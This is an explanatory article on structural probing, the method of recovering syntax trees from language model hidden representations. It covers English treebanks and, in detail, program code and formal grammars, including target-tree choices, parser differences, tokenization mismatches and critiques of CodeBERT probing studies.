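# Structural probing of code and formal languages: recovering syntax trees from language models

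## What a structural probe measures and why it was tried on code

A structural probe tests whether distances between the vectors inside a language model match distances in a syntax tree. Hewitt and Manning devised it for English sentences in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019) and checked its output against trees from human annotators. Other researchers have since applied it to program code, arithmetic expressions and strings generated from invented grammars, where software can compute the tree from the rules of the language.

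### Tokens, layers and probes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and, in code, operators and brackets. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token using the other tokens as well, so the same word has different vectors in different sentences. A token's vector at a given layer is called its *hidden representation*. Much of the early probing work examined BERT-base, a model that Google trained to fill in masked words. It has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each vector.

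Training of this kind supplies no syntax trees, but there is still a reason to expect something tree-like in the vectors. Hewitt's essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates it with the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The last six words alone would mean that the store was out of food, but in the full sentence it is the chef who was. A model can better judge which sentence is likely to follow if its vectors link "was" to "chef" rather than to "store".

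A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen property from a language model's hidden representations while the language model stays fixed. If the probe succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the representations hold the property in a form that this sort of probe can extract. Hewitt's essay claims only this, and treats whether the model has learned syntax as a separate question. Designers keep probes small because a large one with enough training data could learn the task on its own.

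### From vectors to a tree

Hewitt and Manning worked with dependency trees, in which every word is a node and an edge joins each word to the word it depends on. The *tree distance* between two nodes is the number of edges on the path between them. In the chef sentence, "chef" is one edge from "was", while "store", the word directly before "was", is four edges away. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that these distances and the undirected tree determine each other. Predicting all the distances is therefore enough to recover the undirected tree, because its edges join exactly the pairs of words at distance 1.

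Raw distances between hidden representations will not serve, because the vectors also carry word meaning and much else. The structural probe first multiplies every vector by a matrix B, which can stretch the directions that matter for syntax and flatten the rest. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden representations of tokens i and j, the predicted tree distance is

‖B·hᵢ − B·hⱼ‖²

that is, the squared ordinary distance between the two transformed vectors. The entries of B are the probe's only parameters, and one B has to serve every sentence. Training looks for the B that minimises

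Σ (over sentences) 1/n² · Σ (over token pairs i, j) | T(i, j) − ‖B·hᵢ − B·hⱼ‖² |

where T(i, j) is the true tree distance and n the number of tokens in the sentence. The inner sum collects the absolute errors over all token pairs. Dividing by n² stops long sentences, which have far more pairs, from dominating the fit.

For a new sentence, the trained probe predicts the distance between every pair of tokens. An algorithm then finds the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of n − 1 edges that connects all n tokens with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of edges in the annotated tree that also appear in this one. It is called the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) because it ignores which end of an edge is the head and what grammatical relation the edge represents. Hewitt and Manning also report a rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and they train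 a second probe, with its own matrix, that fits the squared length ‖B·hᵢ‖² to the number of edges between a word and the root. This number, the word's depth, gives the direction of each edge, because the deeper of two connected words is the dependent.

### Why the distance is squared

A chain of three nodes can be placed at (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), so that each edge has length 1. The two ends are two edges apart in the tree, and the straight-line distance between them is √2. The square of that distance is 2, which equals the tree distance, because the edges meet at a right angle and Pythagoras' theorem adds their squared lengths. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) shows that this works for every tree. If each edge is perpendicular to all the others, a tree of n nodes fits into n − 1 dimensions with every squared distance equal to the tree distance.

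Unsquared distance can also fit the chain, with the nodes in a straight line at (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0). It fails on a root with three children. Each child must be at distance 1 from the root and distance 2 from the other children, so any two children must be on opposite sides of the root. The second and third children are then both opposite the first, which puts them at the same point, at distance 0 instead of 2. With squared distance, the root can be at the origin and the children at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), so every pair of children has a squared distance of 2.

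Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because doing so performed better, but they did not explain why. Taking the square root of a trained probe's output does not change the order of the distances, so the spanning tree stays the same. Squaring affects how closely the distances can fit the tree during training. The fit to real models is still loose. In BERT-large, Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of a single edge ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, whereas the ideal is always 1.

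### What the first experiments found

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and an older model, ELMo, on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. To put the scores in context, they ran the same probe on vectors that could not plausibly contain a parse. The most demanding of these comparisons is an *untrained baseline*, which applies the probe to a network whose weights are wholly or mostly random. For theirs, they passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a randomly initialised layer as wide as ELMo's own.

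| What supplies the distances | Correct edges (UUAS, %) | Rank correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Each word linked to its neighbour, no model | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| Untrained baseline | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

Linking adjacent words recovers nearly half the syntax-tree edges in English newspaper text, and probing a random network adds another eleven points. Training accounts for the gap between this untrained baseline and BERT-large, which is still large at 22.7 points. A small matrix B is enough to obtain this gain, since giving the transformed vectors more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further improvement.

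It is harder to say how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the probe. Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the same matrix but trained it with a standard parsing loss, which compares whole trees instead of pairwise distances. On multilingual BERT, this raised UUAS by 11.1 points in English and gave the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, while the structural probe still did better on distance correlation. Both probes used the same vectors, so the difference came entirely from the training loss.

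Word order also affects the result. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that the probe links two words more readily when they are closer together in the sentence. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) measured how well the probe recovered each of 42 grammatical relations. In BERT-base, three properties of a relation explained about 74 per cent of the variation in these scores: the average logarithmic distance between the words it links, the spread of that distance, and the variety of head words it takes.

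### What a treebank leaves in doubt

A *treebank*, such as the Penn Treebank, is a collection of natural-language sentences with syntax trees assigned under an annotation scheme. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes Universal Dependencies (UD) as an open community effort to annotate many languages consistently. UD covered 90 languages by 2020. Probing experiments treat the treebank's trees as the correct answers, although several things about the treebank are open to dispute.

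Probe scores depend partly on the treebank's annotation conventions. In a clause containing "has chased" and "from the room", Universal Dependencies (UD) makes "chased" the root and attaches "room" directly to it. A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), makes "has" the root and puts "from" between "chased" and "room". The tree distance from "chased" to "room" is therefore 1 under UD and 2 under SUD, and no fact about the sentence determines which is right. Hewitt and Manning hoped that probing for distance instead of headedness would reduce the effect of such choices, but some effect remains. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) combined the distance and depth probes to score directed trees in 13 languages. BERT scored 3 to 4 points higher on average against UD than against SUD. The gap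 exceeded 10 points at some layers for Italian and Japanese, while Basque and Turkish tended to score higher against SUD. Conventional parsers did about equally well on both schemes, so the average gap is not simply due to SUD trees being harder to learn.

Treebanks that follow the same annotation scheme can still differ. *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?* (Zeldes and Schneider, 2023) compared the two largest English UD treebanks and found that the head of "Hong Kong" is "Kong" in one and "Hong" in the other, which changes both words' distances to the rest of the sentence. The analyses in both treebanks also change from release to release.

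Human-annotated trees also contain errors. For the *Thai Universal Dependency Treebank* (2024), an expert re-annotated 20 sampled trees and agreed with the original annotators on 85 per cent of the edges, ignoring labels. Annotators often correct a parser's output instead of starting from scratch, and *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) showed that this biases them towards the parser's output. After controlling for that bias, the paper found that agreement between annotators on English news text was about equal to the accuracy of the best parsers at the time.

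Some sentences have more than one correct tree. In "She saw the man with the telescope", the last phrase can attach to "saw" or to "man". A treebank normally stores only one tree per sentence, so a probe that recovers the other reading loses credit. For example, *AfriSUD* (2026), a treebank collection for African languages, resolved disagreements over annotation until each sentence had a single final version.

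When BERT-large misses 17.5 per cent of the edges, the error may lie in the model, the probe or the reference trees. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?". UD puts the embedded subject ("him" or "he") one edge from its verb in all three. They fitted the probe to 13 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Compared with the "see" type, the probe's distance between these two words was longer in the "expect" type and shorter in the "think" type, in all 13 models and at most layers. They read this as syntactic structure that UD does not record, which an edge score against UD would not count.

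### Grammars, syntax trees of code and the hoped-for advantages

Formal languages start from the rules. A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules that rewrite one symbol into a sequence of symbols and so generate nested structures. This one covers simple arithmetic, with the vertical bar separating alternatives:

```
Expr   → Expr + Term   | Term
Term   → Term * Factor | Factor
Factor → number        | ( Expr )
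```

`Expr`, `Term` and `Factor` are *non-terminals*, which stand for constructs, while numbers, operators and parentheses are *terminals*, which appear in the text. The rules allow exactly one tree for `2 + 3 * 4`, with the multiplication grouped below the addition. Programming languages have larger grammars of the same general kind, and a parser applies them to build an *abstract syntax tree* (AST), the tree of a program's constructs. The AST for `total = price * (count + 1)` has an assignment at the top, whose children are `total` and a multiplication. The multiplication's children are `price` and an addition, and the addition's children are `count` and `1`. In this tree, `count` is two edges from `1`, three from `price` and four from `total`. The AST omits the parentheses, which a concrete syntax tree would keep.

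Hewitt and Manning had suggested trying their probe on other kinds of graph. Code and invented languages had three advantages. The first is that a parser can compute the tree and gives the same answer every time, so people don't have to decide where `count` attaches. This depends on the grammar being unambiguous. If the rules above had specified only that an `Expr` may be `Expr + Expr` or `Expr * Expr`, then `2 + 3 * 4` would have two trees, much like the sentence about the telescope.

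The second is unlimited data. The English Web Treebank, on which many recent probes train, has 16,622 sentences. Researchers who want more English must treat a parser's guesses as correct. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025), for example, used 50,000 single-clause sentences from automatically parsed Wikipedia text. For a formal language, generating another million strings with correct trees takes only computing time.

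The third is control over how strings are generated. In natural text, words far apart in the tree also tend to be far apart in the text, so a probe can score well by using a surface cue such as position. Some control is possible even in English. Diego-Simón and colleagues wrote small grammars to generate test sentences with one to three levels of nesting. Separately, they padded simple sentences with adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", to move the subject and verb apart without adding a competing noun. A separation of three words cut the probe's accuracy on the subject–verb edge by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they could vary only the test sentences. The models and the probe had learned from ordinary text, whose edges are strongly skewed towards neighbouring words. With an invented language, an experimenter can also set the statistics of the training strings.

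All three advantages concern the data and the correct syntax trees used to score the probe. The model, the matrix B and the spanning tree work as they do for English, and it is still hard to distinguish what the model encodes from what the probe has learned. The question is whether, under these conditions, languages with exact grammars give a cleaner test of structural probing than annotated natural language does.

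## Choosing the language and deriving the target tree

Training a structural probe on code first requires choosing the tree it should recover. In dependency trees, such as those Vigneaux and colleagues used, every node is a token, but in the trees that parsers build for code, most tokens are leaves, and the nodes above them stand for constructs such as an assignment or a loop. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022) point out in *AST-Probe* that these upper nodes do not appear in the token sequence. A language model therefore has no hidden representation for them. The last step of Hewitt and Manning's method draws edges between tokens, so it cannot return an abstract syntax tree (AST).

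### Tokens as leaves and operators as heads

The expression `a + b * c` can be drawn as either kind of tree. In the left tree, all five tokens are leaves. In the right tree, each operator is the parent of its two operands, so every node is a token, as in a dependency tree.

```
     sum                     +
   /  |  \                  / \
  a   +   product          a   *
          /  |  \             / \
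         b   *   c           b   c
```

Counting edges along each path gives these tree distances:

| Pair of tokens | Tokens as leaves | Operators as heads |
|---|---|---|
| a and + | 2 | 1 |
| a and b | 3 | 3 |
| a and * | 3 | 2 |
| a and c | 3 | 3 |
| + and b | 3 | 2 |
| + and * | 3 | 1 |
| + and c | 3 | 2 |
| b and * | 2 | 1 |
| b and c | 2 | 2 |
| * and c | 2 | 1 |

The two trees differ only on token pairs that include an operator, because the second tree is the first with each operator moved up into the node above it.

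The minimum spanning tree over the right-hand distances consists of the four pairs at distance 1, so it recovers the operator-headed tree exactly. The left-hand distances give 18 minimum spanning trees, each with a total length of 9. None of them shares an edge with the true tree, because no two leaves are directly connected in it. Edge scores such as UUAS are therefore meaningless for this target, even if the probe predicts every distance perfectly.

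### What leaf distances determine

Leaf distances can still identify the tree by another route. Take the four tokens `a`, `+`, `b` and `c`, split them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, and add up the distances within the pairs:

- a with +, and b with c: 2 + 2 = 4
- a with b, and + with c: 3 + 3 = 6
- a with c, and + with b: 3 + 3 = 6

In any tree, the two largest of these sums are equal, which is called the *four-point condition*. The smallest sum shows which tokens pair together, and half the gap between it and the others, here 1, is the length of the path separating the two pairs. If a full table of distances meets the condition for every four tokens, it fits exactly one branching shape with one set of edge lengths. The table does not record the names of the constructs or which node is the root. It also does not record a node with only two neighbours as a separate node,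 since such a node only adds length to an edge.

In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) fitted Hewitt and Manning's matrix to the distances between leaves in the syntax trees of Python, Java and PHP functions. In their example, the keywords `for` and `in` share a parent, so they are 2 edges apart. The researchers justified the target with the argument used for dependency trees, that two nodes are neighbours if their distance is 1. This argument doesn't apply here, because two leaves of a syntax tree are never at distance 1. The four-point condition is a better justification. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) evaluates distance prediction on pairs 2 to 6 edges apart, where 2 is the smallest distance possible between two leaves.

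A probe's distances are never exact, but small errors don't change the recovered tree. If each distance is wrong by at most ε, each sum of two distances is wrong by at most 2ε, and the correct pairing keeps the smallest sum as long as 4ε is less than the true gap between the sums. With edges of length 1, that gap can be as small as 2, so errors below 0.5 cannot change the pairing, but slightly larger ones can. For example, suppose a probe returns 2.6 for `a` to `+` and for `b` to `c`, and 2.4 for `a` to `b` and for `+` to `c`, so that each value is off by 0.6. The correct pairing then has a sum of 5.2 and the alternative has 4.8, so `a` is wrongly paired with `b`.

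The pattern of a probe's errors matters as well as their size. If the probe lengthens an edge by the same amount on every path that crosses it, the distances still give a tree of the same shape. The uneven edge lengths that Coenen and colleagues found in BERT-large therefore need not prevent an accurate reconstruction. Errors that vary from one pair of nodes to another are more damaging. The resulting distances usually fit no tree exactly, so an algorithm has to search for a close one. Wan and colleagues scored their probe by rank correlation, which does not require rebuilding a tree.

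### Merge heights, operator trees and nesting depth

A more compact target uses only adjacent tokens. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado convert the AST to a binary tree, adding dummy nodes where a construct has more than two children, and record the merge height of each adjacent pair. Five tokens need four numbers instead of ten pairwise distances. Splitting the tokens at the largest number, then repeating this on each side, rebuilds the binary tree. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the probe does not have to predict their exact values.

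The dummy nodes introduce a convention. In the left-hand tree above, `b`, `*` and `c` are three children of one node, and the grammar doesn't group `*` with either operand. Grouping each operator with what follows it, as the example in *AST-Probe* does, gives `a + b * c` the merge heights 4, 3, 2, 1. Grouping it with what precedes it gives 1, 3, 1, 2. Both sequences convert back to the same AST, but the probe has to fit one of them, and the choice changes the first height from the highest to the joint lowest.

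Small changes in definition have similar effects. *CoHalLo* (2025), a method for locating hallucinated code, borrows the encoding but replaces the merge height with the path length from the root to the lowest common ancestor, so low numbers mark the outermost splits. Reversing the heights does not give these depths. For example, if the parentheses in `(a + b) * c` are left out of the tree and each operator is grouped with the operand to its right, the pairs `a`, `+` and `*`, `c` merge at the same depth but at different heights. Scores against the two targets are therefore not directly comparable.

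Reusch and Lehner (2022), in *Extracting Operator Trees from Model Embeddings*, chose operators as heads. They ran the structural probe on formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which most mathematical constructs have a visible symbol, so `\frac` heads a fraction and `^` heads a power. They attached each bracket to the parent of the bracketed subtree. The best of 13 models, a BERT model further trained on mathematical discussions, recovered 70.0 per cent of the edges, compared with 53.2 per cent for the BERT model it started from. The comparison models had all been trained on real text, so the experiment does not show how well an untrained network would have scored.

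Operator-headed trees are harder to define for a whole programming language. The call `f(x)` has no operator between `f` and `x`, and a block of five statements has no token that obviously heads the rest. Someone has to choose a head for each of these constructs, as annotators of English have to choose between "has" and "chased".

Nesting depth is the simplest target for a probe, because it assigns one number to each token instead of one to each pair. If depth counts enclosing constructs, `a` and `+` in `a + b * c` have depth 1 and the other three tokens have depth 2. If it counts brackets, all five have depth 0. Neither count determines the tree in general. In the bracketed lists `((a b) (c d))` and `((a b c d))`, all four letters have depth 2, but `b` and `c` are four edges apart in the first and two in the second. A probe that predicts depth perfectly may therefore have recovered very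 little about which tokens are grouped together.

### Abstract trees, concrete trees and the choice of parser

All four targets start from a parser's output, and parsers differ in how much of the grammar they keep in it. *Evaluating the Impact of Source Code Parsers on ML4SE Models* (Utkin, Spirin and colleagues, 2022) explains that a parser usually first builds a parse tree with one node for every rule it applies. It then produces the AST by removing brackets that the tree's shape already expresses and compressing chains of nodes.

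This compression changes distances considerably. Suppose the arithmetic grammar with `Expr`, `Term` and `Factor` accepts variable names as well as numbers. In its full parse tree for `a + b * c`, the variable `a` is 8 edges from `b` and 7 from `c`, while `b` and `c` are 5 apart. After compression, these distances are 3, 3 and 2. Most of the original length came from rules such as `Term → Factor`, which enforce precedence but add no branching. These rules also put `a` closer to `c` than to `b`, although `a` is equally far from both in the AST.

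Parsers also differ, more subtly, in how they represent parentheses. Python's own AST for `(a + b) * c` places the addition directly under the multiplication, so the path from `a` to `c` has 3 edges. Tree-sitter, a parser generator designed for text editors, keeps a node for the parenthesised expression, so the path has 4. Both trees are correct, but with tree-sitter the probe must also predict whether the programmer typed parentheses, which is visible in the text without any parsing. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado extracted their trees with tree-sitter, and what they call ASTs keep tokens such as `=` as leaves, so they are closer to concrete syntax trees.

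Utkin and colleagues measured the variation by running eight parsers on the same Java methods. The median tree had 28 nodes with one parser and 109 with another, and median depth ranged from 6 to 9. Every pair of parsers differed significantly on at least three of five measures of size, shape and content. *Abstract Syntax Tree for Programming Language Understanding and Representation* (2023) compares four Java parsers and also finds clear differences. JDT, the parser in the Eclipse editor, produced the smallest trees, and ANTLR, a general parser generator, produced the largest.

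These differences affected two models that Utkin and colleagues trained to predict method names from syntax trees. Changing the parser raised the accuracy measure by up to 27 per cent for one model and 5.5 per cent for the other, and the best parser differed between them. These percentages do not carry over to probes, which predict trees instead of reading them, but there is no reason to assume that the choice of parser leaves probe scores unaffected. Utkin and colleagues also found that papers often omit details of the parsing step or name a parser without explaining the choice, which makes published scores hard to compare.

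### What an unambiguous grammar settles

Python's current parser avoids ambiguity by trying each rule's alternatives in order and accepting the first that succeeds. A string that parses this way has exactly one valid parse tree, according to the *Guide to the parser* in the Python Developer's Guide.

A programming language can have more than one reasonable grammar. Python's old parser did not support left recursion, meaning rules such as `Expr → Expr + Term` that begin with the symbol they define, so it had to build a concrete syntax tree before the AST (Python Software Foundation, 2020). Without left recursion, a grammar typically treats `a - b - c` as a flat list of terms and leaves the grouping to a later step. Ignoring nodes with a single child, `a` and `c` are 2 edges apart in the flat tree and 3 in the grouped one. The abstract tree might also change with each Python release, according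 to the documentation's *ast* page.

Two unambiguous grammars can also accept the same strings but group them differently. One might group `a + b + c` as `(a + b) + c` and the other as `a + (b + c)`. The intended calculation sometimes determines which grouping is right. For example, `10 - 4 - 3` should be 3, which requires grouping from the left, since grouping from the right gives 9. For addition in ordinary arithmetic, both groupings give the same total, so the choice is a convention. Code probably has fewer disputed cases than English, but the fact that a parser always chooses the same grouping does not make the alternative wrong.

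Probing for this particular tree also assumes that a model that has learned the language should represent it, which the grammar does not imply either. A model trained to predict missing or upcoming tokens needs whatever information improves its predictions, and some of that information, such as data flow, is not in the AST. Data flow links the places where a program sets a variable to the places where it uses it. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* probes for these links separately and gives an example in which two linked occurrences of a variable are 1,099 tokens apart. A model could rely heavily on such links and encode tree distance only loosely.

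Reusch and Lehner's results may show the same problem. A version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, recovered only 51.3 per cent of operator-tree edges after further training on mathematics, yet it had been among the best systems at finding answers to mathematical questions. Those answers include ordinary prose as well as formulas, so the model may have used little formula structure, or encoded it in a form the probe could not read. An exact grammar rules out annotation error as the cause of a poor probe score, but the experimenter may still have chosen a tree that the model does not use.

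### Matching the model's tokens to the leaves

The parser and the language model also split the text differently. The parser uses the tokens of the programming language's grammar, such as names and operators, while the model uses tokens from a vocabulary of frequent character sequences (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025, *TokDrift*). A long variable name may therefore be one leaf of the tree but four of the model's tokens. Both Wan and colleagues and Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado average the vectors of a leaf's tokens and use the average as the leaf's hidden representation.

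Averaging does not help when one model token covers several leaves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give the example of `def main():`, where the final `():` is a single token. In tree-sitter's tree, the two parentheses are 2 edges apart and the closing one is 3 edges from the colon. If all three leaves get the same vector, any probe must predict a distance of 0 between them. Xu and colleagues counted how often the right-hand edge of a punctuation mark falls inside a model token. For Python code, the rate was 68 per cent with the tokenizers of Qwen 3 and Llama 3 and 25 per cent with Gemma's. The rate exceeded 50 per cent in all six programming languages they tested for every tokenizer except Gemma's.

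Some tokens combine a whole leaf with part of another. In an example from Li and colleagues, `.factorial` splits into `.factor` and `ial`, so the first token contains the dot and part of the name. An experimenter can discard such leaves, which removes much of the punctuation from the test, or merge them into one leaf and recompute the distances. A third option is to insert a space, since `. factorial` splits cleanly and keeps the same grammar tokens, but this makes the input less like the code the model learned from. When Li and colleagues applied rewrites of this kind, along with changes of naming style, the correctness of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's output changed in 6.09 per cent of the affected cases. Two spellings with the same tree can therefore lead to different behaviour and, presumably, different probe scores.

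A model also produces vectors for text that the tree omits. Python's AST has no leaf for a parenthesis or a comment, so those vectors have no target distance. Tree-sitter keeps comments as nodes, but a comment's position in the tree has little to do with program structure. The parser treats a docstring, the description at the top of a Python function, as a single string literal, even though the model may process it as fifty English words. Averaging fifty words into one vector makes little sense, and they cannot be scored separately when the tree does not divide them. Removing comments and docstrings before running the model avoids both problems, but it also hides text that the model would normally use to interpret the code.

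### Very long functions

The number of token pairs grows with the square of a function's length, from 4,950 at 100 tokens to 499,500 at 1,000. Wan and colleagues limited code to a length of 100 when training their probe and averaged its rank correlation over lengths 5 to 50. Such a limit keeps the computation manageable but favours small functions, which have less room for deep nesting. Good results may not extend to the programs where structure is hardest to track.

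Truncating long functions before parsing them is risky. *Grammar-Based Code Representation* (2025) points out that truncated snippets may fail to parse. Tree-sitter tolerates syntax errors and will usually return a tree, but that tree may contain guesses about the missing code. Parsing the complete function first and then discarding the surplus tokens keeps every tree distance between the remaining tokens correct.

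In *DeepCodeProbe*, Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) changed the target instead. They were probing small models built for software maintenance, and estimated that the binary-tree encoding could require predicting more than 4,000 values from a representation with only 128. They therefore numbered the nodes of the original AST level by level, from left to right, and had the probe predict those numbers and the positions of each node's children. This target is smaller but less local, because adding one statement near the top of a program can renumber most of the nodes below it, even though the distances within every other statement stay the same.

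## Testing whether distances between code tokens match the tree

Wan and colleagues fitted the structural probe to the distances between leaves in the syntax trees of real programs and concluded that two language models for code preserve syntax in their hidden representations. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, clustered the vectors of token pairs instead of training a probe. They concluded that code models encode too little information about tree distance, and do so non-linearly. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because counting clusters does not test for the geometry that a structural probe measures.

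### The distance probe on two code models

Wan and colleagues studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which have 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, like BERT-base. Both models were trained on CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from GitHub in six programming languages, together with English descriptions. GraphCodeBERT's training also used data flow, but neither model received syntax trees.

For each layer, the researchers learned a matrix B with the loss that Hewitt and Manning had used for English. They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted distances are in exactly the right order and near 0 when their order is unrelated to the true one. Because they averaged it by length, a rare length counts as much as a common one. The results for Python were:

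| Source of the vectors | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT, before the first layer | 0.60 |
| CodeBERT, layer 1 | 0.69 |
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.85 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.86 |

The correlation peaked at the fifth layer, and GraphCodeBERT scored higher than CodeBERT at every layer in Python, Java and PHP. Wan and colleagues took this as a sign that building syntax into a model's training helps. However, GraphCodeBERT's extra training concerned data flow rather than syntax, and the gap at layer 5 in Python is only 0.01.

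The top scores are almost the same as the 0.85 that Hewitt and Manning obtained from BERT-base on English, but the baseline is higher. CodeBERT reaches 0.60 before its first layer, compared with 0.44 for English word vectors without context. This is probably because keywords and punctuation occupy predictable places in the tree. For example, a probe can learn the typical distance between `for` and `in` from the two words alone. CodeBERT also adds position information to its word vectors before the first layer. If the baseline vectors include this information, the probe could also use the distance between two tokens in the text.

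Wan and colleagues used no other baseline. They did not test an untrained network, so the contribution of training is unknown. Even a layer with random weights mixes information between tokens. In Hewitt and Manning's experiment, one such layer raised the correlation by 0.29 over word vectors without context, whereas five trained layers of CodeBERT raised it by 0.25. A gain of this size is therefore weak evidence of learned syntax, though the models and target trees differ, so the comparison does not show that CodeBERT's training added nothing.

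A correlation of 0.85 also does not show whether the predicted distances could rebuild a function's tree. The correlation rises when the probe ranks distant tokens above close ones, but reconstruction can fail when individual distances are off by little more than half an edge. Wan and colleagues displayed the predicted distances for one function, which resemble the true ones, but they did not build trees from the probe's output. They also ran two separate analyses of attention weights, which control how tokens draw on each other. In one, up to 67 per cent of a head's strong attention weights linked tokens with the same parent. In the other, trees built from attention without training scored 51 out of 100 for overlap with the syntax tree, against 26 for trees that always branch to the right.

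A model trained only on English would have been another useful comparison, and simpler probes had already included one. *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2021) trained a linear classifier to predict which of 20 kinds of syntax-tree node a Java token belongs to. English BERT scored 89.9 per cent, about the same as CodeBERT (89.5) and better than GraphCodeBERT (85.5). *INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) extended the comparison to 15 tasks and eight code models, and BERT was still competitive on some tasks. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) tested whether models could predict the depth of the whole tree and the path from the root to a token, choosing among the 15 most common paths. BERT did worse than the code models on both tasks. Masking the punctuation removed most of this advantage, and PLBART, a code model,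 then scored close to BERT or below it. A token's node type is often obvious from the token itself, but predicting its place in the tree requires context, much of which comes from brackets and separators.

### Clustering token pairs instead of training a probe

Anand and colleagues objected that earlier probes assumed linear encoding without testing it. They used the method from *DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021), which avoids training classifiers. Zhou and Srikumar developed it after finding that a single classifier's accuracy could vary by about 8 percentage points between training runs.

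DirectProbe starts from labelled vectors and proceeds as follows:

1. Treat every training example as its own cluster.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, measuring between their centres.
3. Merge them, unless the convex hull of the merged cluster would overlap with a cluster of another label. In that case, mark the pair as unmergeable.
4. Repeat until no more clusters can merge.

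The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. If two hulls do not overlap, a flat boundary can separate them. When the procedure ends with one cluster per label, a linear classifier can therefore fit the training data perfectly. DirectProbe gives a new example the label of the nearest cluster.

Anand and colleagues sampled 3,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet and removed comments and docstrings. The distance task used 6,500 token pairs from 160 of these functions, with 1,300 pairs at each tree distance from 2 to 6. The first token in each pair was always a keyword from a fixed list, such as `if` or `return`. The second could be any token in one version of the task, but in the other, which drew on 450 functions, it had to be an identifier, such as a variable or function name. They represented each pair as the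 difference hᵢ − hⱼ between the two tokens' vectors, then used DirectProbe to cluster four fifths of the pairs and tested the clusters on the rest.

The identifier version requires finer distinctions. In a function definition, `def` is 2 edges from the function's name, 3 from an ordinary parameter and 4 from a parameter with a default value. Similarly, `if` is 2 edges from `x` in `if x:` but 3 in `if x == y:`. All these names are ordinary identifiers, so a model has to use the surrounding code to tell them apart.

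In GraphCodeBERT's last layer, accuracy fell as tree distance grew:

| Second token | 2 edges | 3 edges | 4 edges | 5 edges | 6 edges | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 9 |
| Identifier | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 7 |

Random guessing among five equally common distances would score 0.20. A second task was to predict whether two tokens were siblings, meaning that they share a parent. It used 3,000 pairs and joined the two vectors end to end instead of subtracting them. When the second token could be any token, accuracy using GraphCodeBERT's last layer was 87 per cent for siblings and 76 per cent for other pairs.

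Anand and colleagues concluded from the accuracies that hidden representations do not hold enough information to predict tree distance. They also found usually about twice as many clusters as labels. They inferred from this that models encode syntactic relations non-linearly, and concluded that a simple probe is not enough to study those relations. If this second conclusion is right, it undermines the whole approach of Wan and colleagues.

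### Why more clusters than labels need not rule out a structural probe

One cluster per label is the right sign of linear encoding when the probe is a linear classifier, because such a classifier divides the space with flat boundaries. A structural probe applies a linear map and then squares the length of the result, which is not a linear operation. The argument below is original analysis, not taken from either paper.

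Suppose a structural probe fits perfectly. For two tokens at tree distance d with difference vector x = hᵢ − hⱼ, this means that

‖B·x‖² = d

The map B places every pair at distance d on a sphere of radius √d around the origin. The five labels therefore form nested shells with radii of about 1.41, 1.73, 2.00, 2.24 and 2.45. The probe gets the label from the radius, but no flat boundary can separate an inner shell from a well-filled shell around it.

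In two dimensions, for example, four pairs at tree distance 6 could lie at (√6, 0), (−√6, 0), (0, √6) and (0, −√6). Their convex hull is a diamond that contains the point (1, 1), whose squared length is 2. A pair at distance 2 located there would overlap with the distance-6 cluster, even though the probe gives the correct distance for all five pairs. A cluster on the circle for distance 6 can cover an arc of at most 48 degrees before its hull reaches the circle for distance 5. If pairs fill both circles densely, DirectProbe therefore needs at least eight clusters for distance 6 alone. Zhou and Srikumar illustrate the same effect with a circular boundary that splits one label into three clusters.

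DirectProbe works on the original vectors, before any map B is applied. With 768 dimensions and only about a thousand training pairs per label, the shells have large gaps, so flat boundaries may sometimes separate them by chance.

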